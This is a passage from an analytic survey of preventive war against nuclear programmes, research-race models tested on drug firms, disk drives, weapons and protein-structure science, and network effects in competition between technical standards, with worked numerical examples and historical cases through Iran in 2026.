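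Statistical studies have not settled the general claim. Robert Rauchhaus (2009) found that pairs of nuclear states were much less likely than other pairs to go to war and more likely to have smaller clashes, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2015) used different methods and found no significant difference in either. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and few pairs of them are serious rivals, so coding one war differently can change the result.

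## Preventive war and the spread of nuclear weapons

Mutual nuclear deterrence begins only when both sides have the bomb. Before that, a government that sees a rival building one can attack while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this preventive war. They distinguish it from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it thinks an enemy is about to strike.

The standard model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that divides the stakes roughly as a war would but avoids those losses. Fearon argued that such a deal can still fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal later. A rising state has this problem because it will be able to demand more once it is stronger.

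### When a declining state should attack

Suppose A is rising and B is declining, and each year they divide a benefit worth 1, such as influence over a region. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. A would win with probability *p₁* this year and *p₂* from next year on. War reduces B's payoff by *c*, and *d* is again the weight both sides give to next year's payoffs.

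Once A is stronger, it will demand so much that B does no better than it would by fighting. The most A can do to prevent an attack today is to let B have the entire benefit this year. B therefore attacks if

(1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d[(1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c]

which simplifies to

d(p₂ − p₁) > (1 − d)p₁ + c(1 − d)²

The left side is the bargaining power B will lose, and the right side is what A can concede today plus the cost of fighting now instead of a year later.

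Suppose the benefit is worth 10 a year and *d* is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 100. War reduces each side's payoff by 15, and A would win 30 per cent of the time if they fought now. B would win the other 70 per cent, so fighting now is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to B.

| A's chance of winning next year | Value to B of fighting now | Value to B of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 55 | 59.5 |
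| 35% | 55 | 55 |
| 45% | 55 | 46 |
| 60% | 55 | 32.5 |

B should attack if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above 35 per cent. If the chance will rise to 60 per cent, both sides would still prefer a permanent deal that gives B 6 of the 10 each year to a war. The deal would be worth 60 to B and 40 to A, and A would get only 15 from a war. But next year A could demand 7.5 and B would have to accept, so B can't believe A's promise to take only 4.

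In this model, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack. Both sides know each other's strength and motives, so better information would not prevent the war.

The result depends heavily on A making all the demands. If B kept everything that the two sides save by avoiding war, waiting would be worth 59.5 to B even with A's chance at 60 per cent, and B would not attack. The damage B would suffer in a war matters surprisingly little, because A's later demands take about as much from B as a war would. With A's chance rising to 60 per cent, B would attack unless that damage were at least 60, or six years of the entire benefit.

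Powell (2006) traced preventive war, pre-emptive attack and bargaining over sources of power to one basic mechanism, and warned that "commitment problem" would be an empty label if the mechanism were different in every case. The argument doesn't depend on where the new power comes from, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies it to superintelligent AI.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon was more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but that is a weaker claim than saying it caused the war. The political scientist Jack Levy also concluded that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

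### The Soviet Union and China

Nuclear weapons should be the clearest cases, since few other developments change a state's military prospects so quickly. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was working on one. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models rivalries of this kind, in which weapons accumulate and either state can attack at any time. In the model, two evenly matched states either arm until neither could win by suddenly building more weapons, or fight at the outset because arming to that level would cost too much. Von Neumann's informal argument for a first strike resembles the second outcome.

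President Truman's government did not attack, partly because it could not be confident of winning. A military study in 1949 estimated that dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing a surrender, and the Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for their first one. Many officials also thought a surprise attack was wrong, and Truman said publicly in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

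An analyst could represent the military doubts as a lower chance of American victory and the moral objection as a larger penalty for going to war, but that would be fitting the model after the fact. The CIA's mistake is more useful because it suggests a general flaw in models that assume states see shifts in power coming. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars in that model, but fewer than in models where states foresee the shift.

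China was the next case. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann reports that President Kennedy seriously considered using force, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action but failed to win his support. According to a later State Department study, a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power in Asia very little. In the model, this means that *p₂* is barely higher than *p₁*. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it, and China tested one the following month.

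The study is good evidence for the mechanism because officials weighed the expected shift in power against the drawbacks of stopping it, much as actors do in Fearon's model. But they also feared a wider war, so they may have used the study to justify a decision they would have made anyway.

In 1969, after border clashes with China, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier, so the best time for a preventive strike had passed. The Soviets may have wanted the question to reach Beijing, which agreed to talks that autumn. If so, they were using the threat of a strike to bargain and may never have intended to carry it out.

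### When governments attack nuclear programmes

A few famous decisions can't show what usually leads to an attack, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Three conditions made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor that of international condemnation seemed to deter states.

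Another team later used the original data and code to reproduce Fuhrmann and Kreps' estimate for earlier violent conflict. That confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. In the 1969 crisis, for example, it is hard to tell whether a state was seriously considering an attack or bluffing.

The finding about retaliation also seems to conflict with the case histories. Fuhrmann reports that the expected military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan. Both can be true if the prospect of such consequences does little to stop governments from considering an attack but often stops them from carrying it out. The statistical study combines the two decisions, so it cannot test this explanation.

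| Target | Potential attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | Egypt | Planned a strike but did not launch it |
| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | Asked for American help, got none and did not strike |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Bombed the Osiraq reactor |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Approved a raid, then cancelled it |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Considered force, then made a deal |
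| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Bombed the al-Kibar reactor |

Fearon's condition alone would not identify these pairs. Britain's bomb also greatly increased its military power, but nobody expected the United States to attack British laboratories, because the two allies had little to fight over. *Hedging for Better Bets* adds uncertainty about whether the rivals' interests conflict. In that model, a declining state can contain a rising one by limited means and watch how it behaves. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. This prediction is closer to what Fuhrmann and Kreps found.

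North Korea's 1994 deal fits another of Fearon's predictions, that a rising state may limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. The deal did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The Osiraq raid fits the conditions well, since Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973 and Saddam Hussein was an autocrat. It does not fit Fearon's account of the motive, in which the attacker fears a worse bargain. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, justified the raid by warning of "another Holocaust", so his stated fear was of attack. Leaders have reason to give the most alarming justification in public, but given the history of the Jewish people, Begin probably meant it.

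Fuhrmann gives another reason to doubt that states attack to protect their bargaining power. A study of more than 200 coercive threats between 1918 and 2001 found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others at coercion. If leaders understood this, they would expect a smaller shift in bargaining power than Fearon's model suggests and would attack less often.

### Hidden programmes and mistaken wars

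*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) gives a different explanation for the rarity of preventive war. Monteiro notes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth seldom shifts power both far and fast. Most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. If its rival can see the investment and would attack in response, the state is better off not investing. In the example above, A gets 45 from peace if it doesn't arm, but only 15 if it arms openly and B attacks. B's threat therefore keeps A from arming, and no war occurs.

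If A can arm in secret, it may try to finish a weapon before B finds out, so B has to decide on suspicion whether to attack. If a secret programme would raise A's chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent, then by the figures in the table B should attack once it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that A has such a programme. At that threshold, five in six attacks would hit a state that was not arming.

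Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years, American leaders said he was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and the invaders found no active programmes. The theory shows how a rational government could make this mistake. But Debs and Monteiro knew the outcome when they built the theory. Uncertainty about Iraq's weapons was also shrinking as the war approached. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. A government concerned mainly about uncertainty had good reason to let them continue. The war is easier to explain if American leaders also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

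Syria built its reactor secretly with North Korean help, as the theory predicts a state will do if it expects rivals to attack once they find out. Israel discovered the reactor in 2007 and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the air force could have destroyed it with "no sweat", but he refused because an attack without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it alone. Both governments were considering the same target with much the same intelligence, so they probably chose differently because Israel, which borders Syria and had fought it repeatedly, felt more threatened.

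### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran offers a rare chance to check a published forecast. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, published in January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than media coverage implied. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought in several wars, and noted that neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran's facilities were dispersed and possibly hidden, and its scientists could rebuild them.

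No such attack came for more than thirteen years. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day war, and on 28 February 2026 they attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The forecast gave no probability or end date, so these attacks can't strictly refute it. One of its conditions had also changed, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024. That supports the claim that violence makes an attack on a nuclear programme more likely, although the 2024 exchanges were much smaller than the wars Fuhrmann and Kreps had in mind.

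Their doubts about effectiveness hold up fairly well. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency has also been unable to check Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further.

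The Iranian case is mixed evidence for Debs and Monteiro's theory. Before the 2025 war, Iran enriched uranium close to weapons grade while inspectors measured it, despite years of Israeli and American threats. Under the theory, the threat of war should have deterred such visible investment. A defender could answer that Iran stopped short of building a bomb, the last step, which it could have hidden. American intelligence agencies had assessed in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, so the attackers acted without conclusive evidence, as the theory allows.

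The second attack is harder to explain as prevention, since Iran's main enrichment plants were already in ruins. American and Israeli officials also cited Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and its killing of protesters. But the first attack had created new uncertainty, because Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. This November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and Associated Press reports that it also demanded that information about its programme be kept confidential. Both positions illustrate Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

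Both attacks came while Iran and the United States were negotiating, which points to a commitment problem that Fearon's model of a rising state leaves out. Iran cannot be sure that giving up its uranium would protect it from another attack. In early November, a senior Iranian official said the two sides were still far from a deal, and Donald Trump would not rule out further combat (Hafezi and Choukeir 2026, *Iran, US still far apart on deal*).

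### Forecasts of how many states would get the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that by the 1970s an American president might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them at the time, and nine have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a handful of bombs and dismantled them.

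Kennedy's warning was based on officials' estimates of which countries would be able to build a bomb, not on a formal model. Many countries that could have built one, including Sweden, West Germany and Japan, chose not to. Kennedy also meant the warning to prompt action. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, American alliances and pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan probably helped keep the number of nuclear states down, so the low number does not prove that the danger was imaginary.

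Later analysts feared "tipping points" and "proliferation cascades", in which one new nuclear state prompts its neighbours to follow. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues for examining such fears through history as well as theory. China's test helped push India towards the bomb, and India's programme pushed Pakistan towards it. But Japan and South Korea have not followed North Korea, and no Arab state has followed Israel.

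Formal theorists mostly studied what would happen if more states had the bomb, rather than how many would get it. In 1982 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker used an expected-utility model to argue that selectively spreading nuclear weapons could reduce the risk of war. No government adopted this policy, so the claim remains untested.

The most discussed forecast about a single country also relied on verbal argument. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, John Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Ukraine should keep the Soviet weapons on its territory because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. He thought Ukraine was unlikely to hand them to the country it feared most. Within a year Ukraine agreed to give them up, and the last warheads left in 1996. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized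 Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Mearsheimer was therefore wrong about what Ukraine would do and right that it would be in danger. It is less certain whether the weapons would have protected it. Ukraine did not have operational control of them, and trying to gain it might have provoked the preventive attack that this kind of theory predicts.

Fearon's model would have led to the same wrong prediction about Ukraine. Fearon argued that states resist handing over anything that increases a rival's future bargaining power, and gave the example of Finland, which refused to cede a few islands in 1939 partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there. Ukraine had similar reasons for distrust, but it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory when it was under heavy pressure from Washington and Moscow and needed fuel and money.

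### How often preventive attacks should happen

Taken literally, Fearon's model predicts far too many preventive wars. In the example, a rise of a few percentage points in a rival's chance of winning is enough to cause a war, and a working bomb should matter more than that. Ten states, counting South Africa, have built nuclear weapons, and no government bombed any of their programmes before they succeeded. This count slightly overstates the model's failure, because it excludes any state that never built a weapon because its facilities were destroyed early enough.

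Part of the gap arises because the model includes only a few of the options governments have. Governments can also impose sanctions, sabotage equipment or target the people who build the weapons. Georgia Tech researchers count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes.

The newer models come closer to actual behavior by adding uncertainty, visible investment or limited containment, but none of them predicts how often states attack. That would require estimates of how likely each side was to win, how much it would lose by fighting and how patient it was, all made without relying on what it later did. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that even these estimates might not be enough, because states would notice any observable condition that reliably led to war and adjust to it. On this argument,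 the conditions that theorists blame for war must also exist among states that stay at peace.

The models and statistics are better at identifying which programmes are at risk than at predicting when an attack will come. Iran had for decades met two of the conditions Fuhrmann and Kreps identified, an autocratic government and interests opposed to Israel's. In 2024 the third was at least partly met, and Israel also weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defences, which made an attack easier. An analyst using these models could reasonably have said then that the danger had grown, but would have had no basis for saying whether an attack would come in 2025, 2035 or never.

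## Research races between firms, scientists and weapons programmes

A state that fears a rival's weapons programme can attack it or try to get the weapon first, much as firms compete for a patent and scientists for a discovery. Economists call such a contest a research race when the first to finish takes all or most of the reward. Since the late 1970s they have modelled these races in two main ways. In a memoryless race, breakthroughs arrive at random and past work gives nobody a lead. In a step-by-step race, progress accumulates and each rival can see who is ahead.

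### Memoryless races

Glenn Loury published an influential memoryless model in 1979, and Tom Lee and Louis Wilde altered it a year later. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm spends *x* a year, which gives it a success rate *h(x)*. A rate of 0.1 means that a firm working alone would wait ten years on average. If the rivals' rates add up to *a*, the prize is worth *V* and the firm discounts the future at a rate *r*, its expected profit is

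(h(x)V − x) / (r + a + h(x))

The numerator is what the firm expects to win in a year minus what it spends. The denominator grows when any firm's success rate rises, because the race then ends sooner. The formula does not include how long a firm has been working, so in the model a firm with ten years of research is no closer to success than a newcomer.

In this version a firm pays only until somebody wins. Extra rivals shorten the race, so each firm spends more each year because it expects to pay for less time. Loury assumed that firms pay the whole cost at the start. Rivals then reduce a firm's chance of winning without reducing what it pays, so each firm invests less. The table shows both versions for an invented prize of 100 and a discount rate of 10 per cent. A success rate of 0.1 costs either 3.3 a year or 12.5 at the start, and doubling the rate costs four times as much.

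| Firms | Each firm's rate, paying yearly | Average wait | Each firm's rate, paying at the start | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 10 years | 0.100 | 10 years |
| 2 | 0.118 | 4.2 years | 0.094 | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 0.127 | 2.6 years | 0.085 | 3.9 years |
| 5 | 0.136 | 1.5 years | 0.073 | 2.7 years |

Both versions predict that more firms will bring the discovery sooner. Their assumptions differ only in when the firm pays, but that changes the prediction about whether competition makes each firm try harder.

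Racing can also resemble a prisoner's dilemma. When two firms pay for research each year, each spends 4.6 a year, about twice the 2.3 that would give both the highest profit. Neither firm can gain by cutting back alone. This spending is not necessarily wasteful for society, since the public may benefit from getting the discovery earlier.

### Step-by-step races

Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983, and Christopher Harris and John Vickers in 1985 and 1987, studied races in which past work counts. In a simplified example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and one of them completes a step in each round. A firm's chance of completing the step equals its share of that round's spending, and neither firm gets its money back.

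| Steps A still needs | Steps B still needs | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

When both firms need one more step, each spends 25 and wins half the time, so the position is worth 25 to each. If A needs one step and B needs two, A gets 100 if it wins the next round and a position worth 25 if it loses. B gets only that position worth 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it has much less reason to spend. When B is two steps behind, it spends almost nothing, and A can win while spending little.

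The theory predicts that rivals compete hardest when they are level and near the end, that leaders spend more than laggards, and that a wide gap effectively ends the contest. Fudenberg and colleagues found that when progress is predictable, even a small lead can make the laggard drop out at once. The race stays competitive if the laggard can leapfrog the leader.

### Drug companies and their rivals' budgets

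Testing either kind of model requires detailed data, because a large firm runs many projects and its total research budget is a poor guide to its effort in any one race. For *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained internal records on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies, covering more than 17 years. The industry was a promising test case because observers often cited it as a prime example of racing.

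The researchers found little sign that the companies were racing. Once they allowed for changes in scientific opportunity and demand that affected every firm, one company's spending on a programme was only weakly correlated with its rivals' spending, and changes in spending were not correlated at all. The best predictor of a company's spending was its own past spending, much as domestic factors explained most of the superpowers' arms purchases.

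A company's research was also more productive when its rivals' research went well, apparently because the company learned something useful from their success. In a strict winner-take-all race, a rival's success would leave one fewer prize to win.

Cockburn and Henderson concluded that extreme models of wasteful racing probably describe the drug industry poorly, but they did not claim to have refuted strategic models in general, because some version of the theory can produce almost any pattern of spending. Their data also cover only the search for promising drugs, and companies may race harder in clinical development, where the prize is closer and easier to see. Four drug companies helped pay for the study, and the finding was convenient for the industry, though this is not evidence of an error.

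### Leaders and laggards in disk drives and computers

Makers of computer disk drives competed on how much data they could store in a given space, so outsiders could see who led and by how much. Josh Lerner used this in a 1997 study, *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, and found that firms behind the leader innovated more. The result held after controlling for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and firms entering or leaving the industry. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and where many firms were entering. Firms in those settings have less reason to watch a particular rival, so the pattern supports a strategic explanation.

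It is also the opposite of what the step-by-step example predicts. Lerner instead linked it to Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 finding that a firm with a profitable product can gain less than a newcomer from replacing it. If the old drive earns 60 and the new one will earn 100, the incumbent gains 40 by innovating and a newcomer gains 100. But the incumbent also has a reason to hurry, because a newcomer that innovates first will take some of the 60.

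Igami (2013) estimated the size of these opposing forces from data on disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Incumbents had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to introduce new drives first, yet they introduced them later. Fear of losing sales of their existing drives explained at least 51 per cent of the delay. That figure comes from simulating what firms would have done without this fear, so it depends on the model being roughly right. It suggests that a leader may delay a new product to protect its existing sales, however close its rivals are.

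*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* divides the same industry's history into product generations. Small firms tended to sell their inventions themselves when they opened a new generation, but to license them to other firms once a generation was mature. Leadership persisted within mature generations, so an analyst who looked only at those years could conclude that a lead is hard to overturn.

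Tarun Khanna's 1995 study of the high-end computer industry found a similar pattern. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) groups it with Lerner's study and a 2004 study by Dirk Czarnitzki and Kornelius Kraft. All three found that firms that were behind tried to catch up, and that challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position.

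Release timing and copying could explain some of this. A firm that has just released the best product has little to release the next year, while its rivals' next products are still in development. Firms that are behind can also copy the leader. Either would make the firms behind appear to try harder, even if no firm was reacting to who was ahead.

### A patent race in the laboratory

An experimenter can remove these complications by setting the prize, the costs and the rules. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people compete in a race based on Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and compared their investments with the model's predictions.

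| Prediction | What players did |
|---|---|
| Level rivals invest more near the end | They did, but players generally invested more as they progressed |
| Investment depends on the gap in a particular way | Mostly not as predicted |
| Leaders invest more than laggards | Not unless the laggard was far behind |
| A wide gap leaves the leader almost unopposed | It did not |

The one successful prediction is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because people who spend more whenever the finish is near will also do so when level, even without the model's reasoning. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory. A defender could attribute the failed predictions to players who enjoyed winning for its own sake, or who could not work backwards from the finish as the theory requires. Both explanations are plausible, but managers and generals may share these traits.

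### Weapons programmes that fell behind

In 1999 the political scientist Vally Koubi applied the theory of research races to military technology. In Koubi's model the state that falls behind increases its effort, which contradicts the prediction that laggards quit. Koubi found that the American and Soviet programmes for ballistic missiles and missile defence followed this pattern.

A possible reason is that losing has different consequences for firms and states. A firm that leaves a patent race only forgoes the prize, whereas a state that stops developing weapons still faces its rival. But adding a penalty for losing is not enough to reverse the prediction. In the step-by-step example, fining the loser 100 has the same effect as doubling the prize, so everyone spends twice as much and the laggard still spends less than the leader.

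The prediction reverses if each further step behind does more damage than the last. Suppose being level is worth 0, one step ahead 10, two steps ahead 15, one step behind −30 and two steps behind −100. After the next round, a state one step behind will be at either 0 or −100, while the leader will be at either 15 or 0. Under the earlier rule for who gets the step, the laggard spends 11.3 and the leader 1.7.

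The Soviet atomic bomb fits this reasoning well. The Soviet project was small until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Within weeks Stalin had turned it into a crash programme, whereas in a patent race the American success would have left nothing to win. The Soviets tested a bomb four years later.

The missile programmes followed a similar course. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The United States then expanded its missile and space programmes and soon took the lead. It first tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads in 1968, and the Soviets tested theirs in 1973. The Soviets began building a missile defence system around Moscow in the early 1960s, and the United States decided in 1967 to deploy its own.

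These cases can't show much by themselves, because Koubi knew the history before building the model and both superpowers had domestic reasons to keep developing weapons. The American long-range missile programme, for example, already had top priority two years before Sputnik. A laggard can also try to counter the leader's weapon instead of matching it. After President Reagan announced a large missile-defence programme in 1983, the Soviet Union started more research of its own, but it came to favour cheaper methods of getting missiles through a defence.

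The Manhattan Project is a harder case for any race model. Fear of a German bomb had driven the American programme, but Germany gave up on building one during the war in 1942. By late 1944, American investigators had learned from captured documents that there was no German bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but the rest of the programme continued at full speed. A race model would predict less effort once the only known rival had dropped out. However, the war with Japan gave the programme another purpose, and by then it had factories, staff and momentum.

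### How racing affected research on protein structures

These studies measure effort or innovation, but a racer can also save time by working less carefully. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers typically grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure's quality.

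In their model, a scientist decides whether to invest in starting a project and then how long to work on it. More time improves the work but raises the risk of being beaten to publication. If *P* is the project's potential, *m* the time spent and *Q(m)* the quality reached, the scientist maximises

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × expected share of the credit

As in the memoryless models, rivals cannot see each other's progress. Losing reduces a team's reward but does not eliminate it. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a structure received 21 per cent fewer citations. If being beaten lowers a paper's value by 21 per cent and another month's work would raise it by 1 per cent, the extra month is worthwhile only if the risk of being beaten during it is below about 5 per cent.

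The model predicts that important projects will attract more competitors, so scientists will finish them faster but do them less well. Hill and Stein needed four measurements to test this.

- For importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite a structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.
- For competition, they looked for two teams with near-identical proteins, where the loser had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public.
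- For speed, they took the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure.
- For quality, they combined the sharpness of the data, the fit between model and data, and the share of implausible bond angles. The archive calculates or checks all of these, so authors can't flatter their own work.

They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. In ordinary university and company laboratories, the more important proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, though races were rare in both groups. Scientists finished projects on the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner than projects on the less important ones, which took 1.8 years. The quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure below roughly three quarters of the others.

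The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size reduced the gap by only about 10 per cent, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used publicly funded "structural genomics" groups as a comparison. These groups aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to fear being beaten. If difficulty caused the gap, it should have been just as large among these groups.

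The drop in quality on more important proteins was smaller in the genomics groups than in ordinary laboratories. Both produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, and the gap widened as importance rose. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. The table compares these results with two other tests.

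| Comparison | Time saved | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months | 0.7 standard deviations |
| The same, after subtracting the genomics groups' pattern | Over 4 months | 0.4 standard deviations |
| Effect of the extra competition over human proteins | About 2 months | 0.2 standard deviations |
| Survey of structural biologists, rival likely or unlikely | 6 months | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

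The third row relies on human proteins attracting more races than similar proteins from other species, probably because of their medical uses. It shows the effect of competition only if human proteins don't differ in any other way that affects quality. They were slightly less complex on average, which makes the result more convincing, but medical interest could also bring different funders and deadlines.

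The survey avoided that problem by assigning scenarios at random. Among 309 structural biologists, those told that a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, while those told that one was likely said 11 months. The projects were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the people contacted replied. Still, when Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, including ecology, immunology, optics and social psychology, competition shortened the planned time in every field and usually reduced planned checks.

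Structures that had actually been in a race were finished sooner but were no worse than others, which is awkward for the race model. Hill and Stein explain that scientists react to the risk of a race, and that records of actual late-stage races measure that risk poorly. The survey gives this some support. Even for an unimportant project, respondents put the chance of a rival at 57 per cent, whereas the archive shows races for fewer than 10 per cent of structures. Either the archive misses most races or scientists greatly overestimate the competition. In both cases, fear of a rival could lower quality where the archive shows no race.

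Improved versions by other scientists later closed about 75 per cent of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost of repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The range is wide because nobody recorded why scientists repeated work on a structure, and some would have done so even if the first team had taken its time. The estimate leaves out any benefit from having a rough structure earlier or from competition making scientists work harder.

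Structural biologists once had an informal custom that kept them from racing each other. If a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left that protein to them. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists became secretive about their work. Some journals have since tried to reduce the reward for coming first by promising to treat papers from beaten teams like any others.

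### Which predictions hold across different races

The best-supported prediction is that fear of being beaten makes people finish sooner and take less care. It applies only when coming second carries a real penalty and the work improves steadily with time. A field that depends on sudden insights might not show the same loss of quality. The evidence comes mostly from scientists, and much of it from one field, so applying it to firms or governments needs further argument.

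Predictions about who tries harder depend much more on the form of the race. In the models, laggards should quit if there is one prize, progress is visible and catching up takes many steps. They should keep going if they can copy the leader, jump to a new generation of technology or suffer more with each step they fall behind. Disk-drive makers and the superpowers were closer to the second case, and both kept going. The prediction that each competitor spends more when it has more rivals is weaker still. It depends on when competitors have to pay their costs, and the drug companies' budgets gave it little support.

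A forecaster therefore has to decide beforehand which form a race takes, using evidence about what happens to the runner-up. The AI race models built on this theory require the same choice.

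## Competition between technical standards

The firm that finishes a research race first does not always win the market, because customers may settle on a rival's incompatible product. Sony released the first practical home video recorder in 1975, but a format released a year later eventually replaced Sony's in the shops. Economists began to model such contests in the 1980s. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, analysed products that become more useful to each owner as more people use them, which is now called a network effect. A telephone has a direct network effect, because each new user is another person to call. A video player has an indirect one, because film studios release more titles for a player that many people own.

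### How a small lead can decide the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how network effects can let chance decide which standard dominates. In a simplified version of Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between formats A and B. Half prefer each format. A buyer's preferred format is worth 10 and the other is worth 6, but each existing owner of a format adds 0.2 to its value. Someone who prefers B therefore buys B as long as A's lead is 20 owners or fewer. Once A leads by 21, its larger network outweighs that preference, and everyone buys A from then on.

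| A's lead in owners | Chance that A takes the market |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 86% |
| 21 | 100% |

A market that starts with no system ahead reaches this point after 441 purchases on average, so the order in which a few hundred people happen to buy can decide what millions buy later. *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) calls it tipping when one system gains an edge and then pulls away from its rivals.

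Users can also stay with a worse standard, as Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner argued in the mid-1980s. Suppose 20 people own A, which is worth 10 by itself, and a new format B is worth 13. The same network effect adds 3.8 for each owner when all 20 use one format, so each now gets 13.8 from A and would get 16.8 if everyone moved to B. Anyone who moved alone would get only 13. This is a stag hunt, and the owners may stay with A even if switching is free.

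Expectations matter because a sensible buyer cares how many people will own a format in the future. If everyone expects A to win, even people who prefer B should buy A, and the expectation comes true. The same holds for B, so there are multiple equilibria, which also make stag hunts hard to test.

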